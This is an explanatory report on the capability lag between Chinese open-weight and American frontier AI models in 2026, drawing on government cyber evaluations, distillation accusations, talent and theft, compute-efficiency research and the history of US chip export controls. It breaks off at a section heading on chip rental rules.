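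In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found the model's overall capability similar to that of GPT-5.2, from December 2025, a lag of six months. Here too the developer had claimed more, placing GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 in coding, but on PortBench it scored 42 per cent, compared with 61 per cent for Opus 4.8. It did better in cyber skills, matching Opus 4.6, which was four months old.

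*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), also found a shorter lag in cyber skills. It puts GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro four to seven months behind closed models, compared with six to ten months for open-weight models from January to September 2025. AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program. It also ran each model ten times through a simulated attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours.

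GLM-5.2 was four months behind on the short tasks and nearly seven on the long attack. V4 Pro was five months behind on the short tasks, but on the long attack it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model seven months older that was not itself at the cyber frontier. V4 Pro was therefore at least seven months behind on the long attack, and the headline range somewhat understates its lag. AISI warns that its tests don't measure other capabilities. It also doesn't assume that open-weight models will repeat the large jumps that Anthropic's Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

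| Published | Tester | Tests | Follower | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | General index | Open-weight models since 2023 | About 3 months |
| May 2026 | CAISI | Five fields | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | General index | Open-weight models since January 2026 | 4 months |
| July 2026 | CAISI | General capability | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| July 2026 | CAISI | Cyber | GLM-5.2 | About 4 months |
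| July 2026 | AISI | Cyber | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4–7 months |
| October 2026 | Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* | Cyber | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |

The cyber figures rise between July and October, but they come from three organisations that used different tests, so the rise is weak evidence of a widening gap.

### Kimi K3

Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and published its weights ten days later. The company said K3 was weaker overall than Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol but beat Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on benchmarks that included coding and agentic tasks, in which a model works through many steps on its own. The first independent results broadly supported this. News Anyway's *Kimi K3 AI Model Rattles Markets and Splits Expert Opinion* (2026) reports that K3 ranked third on the Artificial Analysis index, with a score of 57. K3 also came first in frontend coding (building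 the visible part of websites) on Arena, a site where users vote on models' answers.

By mid-September K3 had fallen to ninth on the Artificial Analysis index, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). Several newer American models had overtaken it. Rank is a poor measure of how far apart models are, because a model can lose six places to rivals that are only slightly better.

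K3 did much worse in the only government test of it so far, which covered cyber skills alone. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) used ExploitBench as its main benchmark, in which a model must turn a known flaw in part of the Chrome browser into a working attack. K3 scored 32 per cent. The leading American models averaged 76.2 per cent, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The most serious kind of attack lets an intruder run any code on the target machine. K3 managed this in none of the 41 tasks, while the best models managed it in 20 on average. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack once in ten attempts.

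Even the American models that Moonshot said K3 could beat seem to be better at building attacks. In CAISI's tests earlier in July, Opus 4.8 scored 38 per cent on ExploitBench and GPT-5.5 scored 41. Conditions differed slightly between those tests and the later ones, since GLM-5.2 scored 21 per cent in the first and 24 in the second, but that difference is smaller than K3's shortfall. Moonshot's claim may still hold for the benchmarks it named. UK AISI and CAISI call their results preliminary. They could run only a few tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model, and they tested the American models with some safeguards switched off that ordinary users cannot disable.

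Customers may not notice a gap that shows up clearly in testing. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that K3 and GLM-5.3 can do many of the coding and agentic tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow, whereas nobody used DeepSeek's R1 for valuable work in early 2025. A model six months behind the frontier may be good enough for a company with routine programming to do.

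### Why the open-weight lag is not the national lag

Epoch AI's four-month figure measures how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. It is often treated as China's lag behind the United States because the strongest open-weight models are now Chinese. The earlier three-month average partly measures the lag of an American company's models, since Meta's Llama family was among the leading open-weight models of 2023 and 2024.

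Some Chinese models are closed, including Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, Qwen 3.6 Plus and the larger Qwen 4. If a closed model were China's best, the lag measured from open-weight models would overstate China's overall lag. In spring 2026 this made little difference, because Qwen 3.6 Plus scored 149.1 on Epoch AI's index, below the open-weight Kimi K2.6.

Models that a company uses internally are harder to account for. Epoch AI's table includes an unreleased mathematics system from Google DeepMind but gives no index score for it. American and Chinese developers may both have better models in-house than any they sell, and outsiders cannot tell which country's companies are holding back more.

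Release dates reflect business decisions as well as technical progress. Smaller Chinese developers must keep releasing models to raise money, according to Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*, while a richer company can wait. If American developers released their models three months after finishing them and Chinese developers after one month, a four-month Chinese lag in releases would mean a six-month lag in finishing models.

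### The gap in compute

The leading American and Chinese developers differ much more in training compute than in test scores. Epoch AI estimates that training Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 (January 2026) took 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP. Its estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5, which it labels speculative, is about eleven times higher, yet the two models were less than 2 points apart on Epoch's index. Kimi K2.5 also scored 22 points higher than OpenAI's GPT-4 (March 2023) with less than a third of the training compute, so compute alone clearly understates what Kimi K2.5 could do. Better algorithms and learning from other developers partly explain how it scored higher with less compute.

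These estimates also leave out much of what developers do with their chips, such as running experiments and serving customers. The total supply of chips may therefore be a better guide to how well a developer can keep up. The Hindustan Times article cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a think-tank in Washington, that overseas rental provides nearly a quarter of China's AI compute and smuggled chips another fifth. By that estimate, more than two fifths of the supply comes through channels that Washington is trying to close. Losing this supply would affect test scores only after a delay, because a model reflects the chips its developer used months earlier.

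In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian considers a shortage of advanced chips and memory the main limit on Chinese developers. She points out that China consistently trailed the US on capability tests over the past year, while commentators kept describing it as catching up. They often cited its engineers, electricity or data, but she thinks none of these can replace the missing chips.

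### Forecasts for 2027

Opinion about the gap changed quickly in the second half of 2026. Just after Kimi K3's release, Shen (2026), in *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*, quoted analysts as saying it could narrow the gap with the United States within "weeks". In late November, Tom's Hardware suggested in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that a lag of three to six months could grow to as much as nine. It reported Artificial Analysis index scores of 65 for the leading American model, Claude Fable 5.2, and 47 for the leading Chinese one, Kimi K3.1 Pro.

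In the summer, Claude Fable 5 and Kimi K3 were only 3 points apart on this index. Most of the new 18-point gap may be real, but Artificial Analysis has changed its method since then, and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 10 points lower than its predecessor did in July. The nine-month figure comes without a calculation. Tom's Hardware also presents Epoch AI's figure of six to seven months for GLM-5.3 as a gap in general intelligence, although Epoch AI measured only cyber skills.

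Release schedules are more specific evidence. According to a Reuters report based on unnamed sources, published in The Business Times as *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, Z.ai has missed its November target for GLM-5.5 and may not release it until the first quarter of 2027 or later. Moonshot's next flagship, Kimi K4, could slip to the middle of 2027. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas compute.

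Longer intervals between releases increase the lag even if each new model is as close to the frontier at release as the last one was. A developer falls further behind every month until its next release. A six-month interval adds three months to the average lag, and a twelve-month interval adds six. Moonshot's average lag would therefore grow by about three months. China's would grow by less if other developers released strong models in between, as Z.ai tried to do in November with GLM-5.4, a smaller model than the one it had planned.

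Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the American companies' measures against distillation to have an effect sooner than the limits on remote access, because those measures disrupt post-training for intermediate releases. In VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), he says the limits will matter more for the large training runs behind flagship models. Paul Triolo told VOA that 2027 would be "a critical year" for finding out whether Chinese chips can sustain such runs. Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, cited a CNBC report that the gap could widen through 2027. The Chinese telecoms analyst Xiang Ligang told the paper that the gap could last "for quite some time", though he thinks China can match or beat the United States at making useful models cheap.

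In June 2026 Elon Musk predicted that a Chinese company would match Claude Fable in early 2027, and Tang Jie, the head of Z.ai, replied that it "won't take that long". Musk's date implies a lag of roughly seven to nine months, close to the pessimistic estimates of November. His forecast will soon be testable, but a fair test requires running the next Chinese flagships on the same benchmarks as the June version of Fable, with the same scoring.

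## How do AI techniques reach rival developers?

Kimi K2.5 came close to GPT-5 on Epoch AI's index with perhaps a tenth of the training compute. Moonshot AI may have invented some of the techniques that made this possible, but building such a model also requires knowing much of what other developers have worked out. That knowledge reaches rivals through published papers and weights, distillation (training a model on the answers of another developer's paid service), employees who change companies, and theft. Papers and weights are public, so anyone can check who used them. Most of what outsiders know about distillation and theft comes from the companies and governments that complain about them.

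### Published papers

A good paper describes a technique in enough detail for others to repeat the work, and a competent team can try it within weeks. The transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, spread this way after researchers at Google described it in 2017. The leading American companies have since become more secretive. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it did not disclose the model's size, design, training data or compute.

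In the best-known case, secrecy gave OpenAI only a short lead. In September 2024 it previewed o1, a "reasoning" model that works through a problem at length before answering, but kept the training method secret. Four months later DeepSeek released R1, which did about as well in mathematics and programming. DeepSeek also published its method, which is simple in outline. The model attempts problems whose answers a computer can check, and training reinforces the attempts that succeed. Even without OpenAI's method, rivals knew from o1 that something of the kind worked, which narrows a search considerably. American officials suspect that DeepSeek also trained on OpenAI's outputs, so R1 is not clear evidence that a rival can rediscover a secret method independently.

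### Open weights, and why some developers publish them

Rival developers can use an open-weight model within hours of its release, and adapting it to a new purpose costs a small fraction of what it cost to build. But developers usually publish weights without the training data or the full training code, so rivals do not learn how to make the next model.

Chinese and American developers build on each other's models. DeepSeek used outputs from its R1 model to retrain smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen family and Meta's Llama family. In *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies 'exploiting' AI models*, O'Brien (2026) reports that Anysphere, the San Francisco company behind the coding tool Cursor, acknowledged basing its latest product on an open model from Moonshot.

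Chinese developers publish their models to attract cloud customers and researchers, and probably also because they are short of chips. A developer that cannot serve users worldwide from its own data centres can let other companies run the model on theirs, and foreign customers who distrust Chinese servers can run it locally. Meta had a different motive for releasing Llama. Mark Zuckerberg argued in 2024 that Meta did not make its money by selling access to models, so giving one away would not reduce its revenue, and that Meta would benefit if the industry built its tools around Llama.

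OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to their models, and the income helps pay for the next training run. They also have a safety argument for keeping weights private, since a company cannot recall published weights and users can strip out the safeguards. A company can still release some models and keep others closed, as OpenAI did in August 2025 when it published the weights of its gpt-oss models but not those of its best models. A company loses very little by giving away a capability that rivals already give away.

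Openly releasing a model's weights hurts the developers just behind the frontier most, because their paid products must compete with a free one of about the same quality. The leader can still charge for its better model, and small companies gain a starting point they could not have afforded to build. Withholding the weights protects the leader's margin but gives rivals a reason to learn what they can from the model's answers.

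### What a student model learns from a teacher

A language model writes by assigning a probability to every possible next word, or piece of a word, and then picking one. Distillation in its original sense, which Hinton, Vinyals and Dean introduced in 2015, trains a student model to match all of a teacher model's probabilities. These carry more information than the chosen word alone because they show how likely each alternative was.

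Customers of a closed model don't receive enough information for this, so developers usually train the student on the teacher's answers alone, as Nathan Lambert, who worked on the open American model Olmo 3, explains in the newsletter Interconnects. The teacher can also write practice problems, clean up existing data and grade the student's work.

Training a model on another model's answers can improve it greatly. In 2025, DeepSeek tested this on a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters. The model scored 47 per cent on a set of competition mathematics problems after reinforcement learning, in which it improved through its own trial and error, and nearly 73 per cent when DeepSeek instead trained it on answers written by R1. R1 had already found good lines of reasoning, so the model did not have to discover them itself.

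Imitating a rival's model has limits. For *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues trained small models on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters liked the results, but the models hardly improved on tasks that the training data did not cover. They reproduced ChatGPT's style much better than its knowledge. Lambert adds that training on another model's answers sometimes makes a model worse, for reasons that researchers don't fully understand.

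Long tasks also expose a student model's weakness at correcting its own errors. Suppose a task has 100 steps and a student gets each step right 99 per cent of the time. If every error is fatal, the student completes 0.99^100, or about 37 per cent, of such tasks. A student with the same accuracy that notices and repairs nine errors out of ten completes about 90 per cent. The two would score almost the same on a benchmark of single-step questions.

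A student model has difficulty learning to recover from mistakes by imitating a teacher, because the teacher's transcripts cover situations that the teacher got into. The student makes different mistakes, which lead it into unfamiliar situations where it is more likely to err again. Ross and Bagnell proved in 2010 that a pure imitator's total error can grow with the square of the number of steps. The usual remedy is to train the student on its own attempts. As Lambert points out, generating those attempts takes most of the compute in reinforcement learning, and another company's model cannot do it for the student. A shortage of chips therefore still limits a developer at this stage.

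The argument that distillation transfers skill at long tasks less well than skill at short ones rests more on theory than on evidence. *A Public Theory of Distillation Resistance via Constraint-Coupled Reasoning Architectures* (Wei and Shu, 2026) offers a related hypothesis about longer tasks but no experiments. AISI's results are consistent with the argument, since GLM-5.2 was four months behind on short cyber tasks and nearly seven on a long simulated attack. But too little reinforcement learning would produce the same pattern in a model that had never been trained on another model's outputs. Transcripts of a teacher model's long tasks also contain some of its mistakes and corrections, which a student model can learn from.

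### The accusations of 2026

American complaints date back to at least 2024, when Microsoft's security researchers saw people allegedly affiliated with DeepSeek taking large volumes of data through OpenAI's API, according to Just Security. In February 2026, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic reported attempts to copy their models. Google described one attempt that used 100,000 queries to its Gemini model, according to Lawfare, and OpenAI wrote to members of Congress.

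Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gave the most detail. It accused three Chinese developers of more than 16 million exchanges with Anthropic's model Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic said that technical records of the requests pointed to the three companies, in some cases to particular employees, and that the timing matched MiniMax's public product plans. It also said that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. If Anthropic is right, developers can begin distilling a new model almost as quickly as they can download an open one.

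On 23 April Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused foreign entities "principally based in China" of copying American models on an industrial scale. A day earlier, a House committee had advanced a bill that would create a public list of the entities responsible and authorise sanctions against them, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*. On 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency linked copying campaigns to DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) reports that the agencies thought the Chinese government probably knew about the campaigns. The targets included versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and xAI's Grok, according to MeriTalk.

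Later that month, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) gave much larger numbers than in February and described campaigns by seven Chinese developers. It published these totals for five of them:

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | Rough daily average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | Over 23 million | 250,000 |
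| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Z.ai | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | 20,000 |

The daily averages divide each total by the length of the period, counting May to July as three full months. They do not measure training data. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their customers' requests to Claude and returned its answers as if their own models had written them. Moonshot saved at least some of these exchanges for training, but nobody outside the company knows what share. Z.ai used most of its exchanges to clean up material it had already collected.

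OpenAI then described, on 30 September, a campaign that involved more than 15,000 users, and attributed the core of the campaign to people linked to Moonshot. In late October *The Information*, citing unnamed sources, reported that Moonshot and DeepSeek had relied heavily on outputs from GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship, to train Kimi K3.1 Pro and a new version of DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* notes that nobody has published server logs or training data to confirm this.

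China's Commerce Ministry called the September advisory groundless and described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, Global Times). The ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies over distillation. Moonshot has denied developing its models through distillation.

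The ministry is right that distillation is a legitimate method. Anthropic itself says so, and notes that developers use it to make smaller versions of their own models. The dispute is over permission, because OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' answers to build competing models. Breaching those terms is not automatically a crime. The Straits Times' *Five ways the US and China clash over AI* (2026) points out that a compromise would require the two governments to agree on what counts as improper distillation and how to gather evidence of it.

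Some evidence comes from Chinese researchers themselves rather than from the accusers. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents for The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. In a November 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described selecting about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translating them, and building 10,750 examples to train a Qwen model. Alibaba researchers reported in April 2025 that they had used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to generate training material in other languages. The papers show that Chinese developers, including Alibaba, have trained models on the output of US models, but they do not come close to confirming the figure of 151 million exchanges, for which Anthropic remains the only source.

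### How much of China's progress does distillation explain?

The three American agencies called distillation "the core" of the companies' development strategy, according to CyberScoop. A US official told Reuters that the government considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers disagreed and said it was one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

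In February, Lambert thought DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would make a negligible difference, but that Moonshot's and MiniMax's might matter more. Assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) per exchange, he estimated that those two companies had collected 150 to 400 billion tokens, compared with 20 billion in a similar dataset for Olmo 3. Even so, he doubted that distillation was crucial to the Chinese companies' skill in post-training. At the same number of tokens per exchange, Alibaba's exchanges alone would amount to 1.5 to 3.8 trillion tokens. If the September figures are accurate, the objection that the volumes were too small no longer holds, but they don't affect his other objection, that turning a teacher model's answers into a better model is a difficult research problem.

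Kratsios himself sees limits to what copying can achieve. In his memo he argued that foreign companies could release models that seem comparable "on select benchmarks", as ASIS International reports, but Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026) adds that he did not think they could reproduce the full capabilities of the originals. This agrees with CAISI's finding that DeepSeek's V4 Pro did worse on several tests DeepSeek had left out than on those it reported. But a developer that reported only the tests on which its model did well would produce the same result without any distillation.

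The report about Kimi K3.1 Pro also counts against the strongest claims about distillation. Even if Moonshot trained the model heavily on GPT-6 Astra's answers, it still scored 18 points below Claude Fable 5.2 on the Artificial Analysis index in November. On the available evidence, distillation probably saves a competent follower months of work on particular skills, but helps much less if the follower lacks the chips and staff to build on them.

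### What the American developers are doing about it

Anthropic uses classifiers, programs that sort requests, to spot patterns typical of distillation. It has tightened verification for some accounts and shares technical indicators with other developers, cloud companies and authorities. It also withholds Claude's full reasoning from customers. Lambert suspects that fear of distillation led Google to hide Gemini's reasoning too. Hiding the reasoning means that honest customers can no longer check how a model reached its answer.

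According to IBTimes UK, Anthropic said early evidence showed that its new safeguards had cut the data harvested by 90 to 99 per cent. Nobody outside the company has verified this, and a developer can only count the harvesting it detects. Reports in October suggested that the Chinese companies had responded by turning to OpenAI, whose defences they considered looser. Stronger safeguards at one company may therefore shift harvesting to competitors with weaker ones.

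Kyle Chan told O'Brien that finding unauthorised distillation among legitimate requests would be like "looking for needles in an enormous haystack". A developer could stop selling API access to its best models and offer them only inside its own products. Lambert thinks no leading developer will do so soon, because too many customers build on the API. In July the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, threatened sanctions and placement on the Entity List, which restricts exports to named organisations. American officials also raised the matter with Chinese regulators in Chengdu that month. The Chinese side said it was open to acting against intellectual property theft but made no concrete promises.

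### People who change jobs or countries

An engineer who joins a rival brings unpublished knowledge, such as which experiments failed and how to keep a training run on thousands of chips from collapsing. Engineers can change employers quickly within California, where the law voids most clauses that forbid employees to work for a competitor. Trade-secret law forbids them to take files, but it can do little to stop them from using their experience and judgement.

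Movement between countries has favoured the United States. MacroPolo, a think-tank in Chicago, traced the careers of researchers whose papers a leading AI conference accepted in 2022. Among the top fifth, 47 per cent had taken their first degree in China and 18 per cent in the United States. However, 42 per cent worked in the United States and 28 per cent in China, up from 11 per cent three years earlier. Seven of the first eleven researchers whom Meta announced for its "superintelligence" laboratory in 2025 were born in China.

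Some researchers study or work in America and then join or found Chinese AI developers. Yang Zhilin, the founder of Moonshot, took his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University. In 2025 Wu Yonghui left Google for ByteDance, and Yao Shunyu left OpenAI for Tencent. But China no longer depends on returning researchers for its best teams. In 2025 Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of Stanford's Hoover Institution examined about 200 researchers named on DeepSeek's papers and found that more than half had never studied or worked outside China. About a quarter had been affiliated with an American institution, most of them briefly.

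Head counts measure where researchers work but not what they know, and one researcher who has run a frontier training project may matter more than fifty without that experience. The Chinese government seems to worry about losing such people. Journalists reported in 2025 that officials had advised AI leaders to avoid travelling to the United States, and that some DeepSeek employees had to hand in their passports.

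### Theft of secrets

In 2024 the Justice Department indicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, for stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Prosecutors said he had copied more than a thousand files to a personal account over about a year. A jury in San Francisco convicted him in January 2026.

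Ding's files described Google's AI chips and the software that makes thousands of them work as one machine. A developer trying to catch up would need this knowledge of infrastructure to use a large supply of chips well. The files did not include the weights of a frontier model, and no public evidence shows that a Chinese frontier model benefited from them. Successful theft leaves few public traces, so a single conviction is weak evidence of how much theft occurs. American officials now also use the word "theft" for distillation, in which the user receives answers that the service was built to give. According to IBTimes UK, the distillation allegations as of late October concerned breaches of service agreements, and no court had established that those breaches occurred.

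### How far techniques go without chips

All these channels matter less if performance depends mainly on compute. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to separate the two. They collected 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, with each model's training compute and its score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects. They then fitted this equation:

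ln(score / (1 − score)) = constant + β × log₁₀(compute) + period + developer + remainder

The left side is the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer, corrected for guessing. β measures the effect of scale. The period term captures progress that all developers share, for instance through papers. The developer term captures what one company does better than others with the same compute, which Mertens and colleagues call its "secret sauce". The remainder is specific to the individual model.

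They estimate β at 0.79, so ten times more compute raises the log-odds by 0.79. A model that scores 80 per cent would score about 64 per cent with a tenth of the compute. Any other effect converts into an equivalent amount of compute by the formula

Compute factor = 10^(effect ÷ β)

A developer in late 2024 could reach a given score with 7.5 times less compute than one in early 2023. Differences between developers can be larger. The most efficient developer needed about 61 times less compute than a typical small developer, while DeepSeek needed only 2.3 times less. Even within one company, models at the 90th percentile of efficiency used compute 41 times more efficiently than those at the 10th.

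At the frontier, however, Mertens and colleagues attribute 80 to 90 per cent of performance to compute. Training compute grew about 5,000-fold between Llama 2 70B and GPT-4.5, the best models in the first and last periods. Techniques mattered far more below the frontier. The compute needed to score 15 per cent fell 50-fold among major developers, and almost 8,000-fold when small developers were included.

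The equation implies that shared techniques help a follower reach the leader's earlier performance with less compute, but do not close the gap if the leader uses them too. Suppose a leader scores 80 per cent and a follower with a tenth of its compute scores 64. If both adopt techniques equivalent to 7.5 times as much compute, the follower rises to 78, nearly the leader's old score, but the leader rises to 89. To catch up, the follower needs better techniques than the leader, more compute, or a way of learning directly from the leader's model.

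The exact percentages are less reliable than this logic. Mertens and colleagues calculate training compute as 6 × parameters × tokens. Their figure for DeepSeek's V3, 10^25.8 FLOP, matches a calculation that uses all 671 billion of the model's parameters. But V3 is designed to use only 37 billion of them for any one token, so the true figure is about 18 times lower. In a check that leaves out uncertain estimates for closed models, V3 replaces GPT-4.5 as the best model, and scale contributes 1.5 to a gain of about 1.8 in log-odds. With the lower figure and the same β, scale would contribute about 0.5. The figure for GPT-4.5 also looks doubtful. It is an outside estimate of 10^27.6 FLOP, about 40 times the level that the largest training runs probably passed in 2025.

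Some of the "secret sauce" is distillation. The smallest model from a major developer to reach 15 per cent was Nvidia's Minitron 4B, at 10^21.4 FLOP. Nvidia made it by trimming and distilling a larger model that, by the same formula, had taken nearly 300 times as much compute. Matching older capabilities therefore takes the least compute for a developer that already has a strong model to distil. Chinese developers are accused of using such models for distillation without permission.

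The data end in March 2025 and come mainly from one benchmark, though a mathematics test gave similar results. Mertens and colleagues excluded ten reasoning models because they could not measure the compute such models use while answering. With those models included, frontier progress appeared less dependent on scale, although scale remained the largest factor.

### Techniques that came from China

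American developers have adopted Chinese techniques for years. In 2015 four researchers at Microsoft's laboratory in Beijing introduced residual connections, which let information skip layers of a network and made very deep networks trainable. Every transformer uses them. In 2021 a company in Shenzhen introduced rotary position embedding, which encodes each word's position in a text. Meta's Llama and OpenAI's gpt-oss both use it. Nvidia has trained reasoning models with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that DeepSeek published in 2024.

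Muon, a procedure for adjusting a model's weights during training, passed between the United States and China in both directions. The American researcher Keller Jordan introduced it in 2024, and the Chinese company Moonshot worked out how to use it on large models and published the result in February 2025. Outsiders can follow these exchanges only where developers describe their models, so they cannot tell how many Chinese techniques OpenAI and Anthropic use in their closed models.

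These cases support the conclusion about shared techniques, since American developers can soon use a technique published in a Chinese paper, and they have more chips to run it on. R1 shows that a technique can do more for a follower while it is still new. DeepSeek put the cost of R1's reasoning training at $294,000, on top of several million dollars for the base model. That was enough to get results near the frontier because even OpenAI had not yet spent much compute on the method.

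## What do controls on chips and computing power do to a rival's progress?

A cheap new method like R1's does not help a follower for long if its rivals can run the same method on far more chips. American export controls are meant to preserve the American advantage in chips, and they have sharply limited what Chinese companies can buy. Their effect on Chinese models is harder to establish, because developers in China have rented or smuggled much of what they could not buy, and the Chinese government has also kept American chips out since 2025.

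### How the rules measure a chip

The controls cover advanced AI chips, the servers that contain them, and related software and technology. Whether a sale needs a licence depends on the chip's performance, its destination, the location of the buyer's headquarters and the intended use. The rules also apply to chips that never enter the United States. TSMC makes Nvidia's chips in Taiwan, but the US government claims authority over them because they are made with American technology.

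BIS measures performance as total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × multiply-accumulate operations per second (in trillions) × bit length

Most of an AI chip's work consists of multiply-accumulate operations, which multiply two numbers and add the result to a running total. The formula counts each one as two operations and multiplies by the bit length, which is the number of binary digits in each number. Nvidia's H100 performs about 494.75 trillion multiply-accumulate operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 2 × 494.75 × 16 = 15,832. It works twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, which gives the same result. If the results differ between bit lengths, the highest one counts.

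Since 2023 any chip with a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800 or more has needed a licence for export to China. Some weaker chips need one too if they have a high performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip. Without that test, a manufacturer could sell many small chips that together did the work of a large one. TPP ignores memory, although memory often limits how fast a chip can generate a model's answers. The H200, for example, has the same TPP as the H100 but more and faster memory.

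### Four years of reversals

The US rules of October 2022 restricted exports to China of chips that combined high processing performance with fast links to other chips. Nvidia responded by making the A800 and H800, which calculated as fast as the A100 and H100 but exchanged data with other chips more slowly. It sold them legally in China for about a year. DeepSeek used 2,048 H800s to train V3, the model on which it built R1.

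The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) ended these sales. It replaced link speed with performance density as a licensing criterion. According to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023), it also effectively extended the licence requirement to 43 countries to stop shipments through third parties. Nvidia then designed the H20 for China. Its TPP is only 2,368, but its memory is fast enough to make it useful for inference.

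In January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which extended the licence requirement to the whole world. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) describes exemptions for 18 close allies and caps for many other countries. A single customer could still receive 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without a licence. The rule also covered the weights of the most advanced closed models. Companies were due to comply from 15 May, but BIS announced shortly before then that it would not enforce the rule. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025) notes that the older controls on China stayed in force. BIS also warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips "risks violating" American rules.

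In April 2025 the Trump administration told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 chip to China, which stopped sales. It relented in July, and in August Nvidia and its competitor AMD agreed to give the government 15 per cent of their revenue from such sales. The arrangement was legally awkward because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports and export law forbids fees for licence applications. At the end of August Nvidia said that the government had not yet published a regulation to implement it.

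In December 2025 Trump went further and said he would allow sales of the H200, which has nearly seven times the H20's TPP. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions that followed in January. Nvidia may ship no more than half as many chips to China as it ships to American customers, and an independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips. The government collects its 25 per cent as an import tariff, which Nvidia pays when the chips enter the United States on their way from Taiwan to China, although news reports often call it a share of revenue.

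By then Beijing was also obstructing sales. In July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the H20, and officials discouraged companies from buying it. Nvidia sold only about $50 million of H20s in the quarter that ended in October 2025. In November 2025 Reuters reported that China had barred foreign AI chips from state-funded data centres.

Nvidia had somewhat more success with the H200, though sales were slow. Washington approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, according to Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*. None had bought any by April 2026, but in the quarter that ended on 25 October Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion worth of chips from its Hopper generation, which includes the H200. Several large internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s. About 600,000 more were in storage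 in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports.

On 17 November 2026 Colette Kress of Nvidia told investors that the company was no longer shipping licensed Hopper chips to China. She did not say why or for how long. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, pointed out that China had already been refusing most deliveries, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). The halt therefore probably hurts Chinese developers much less than the American approval of ten large buyers would suggest.

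### Renting chips abroad: the rule of November 2026

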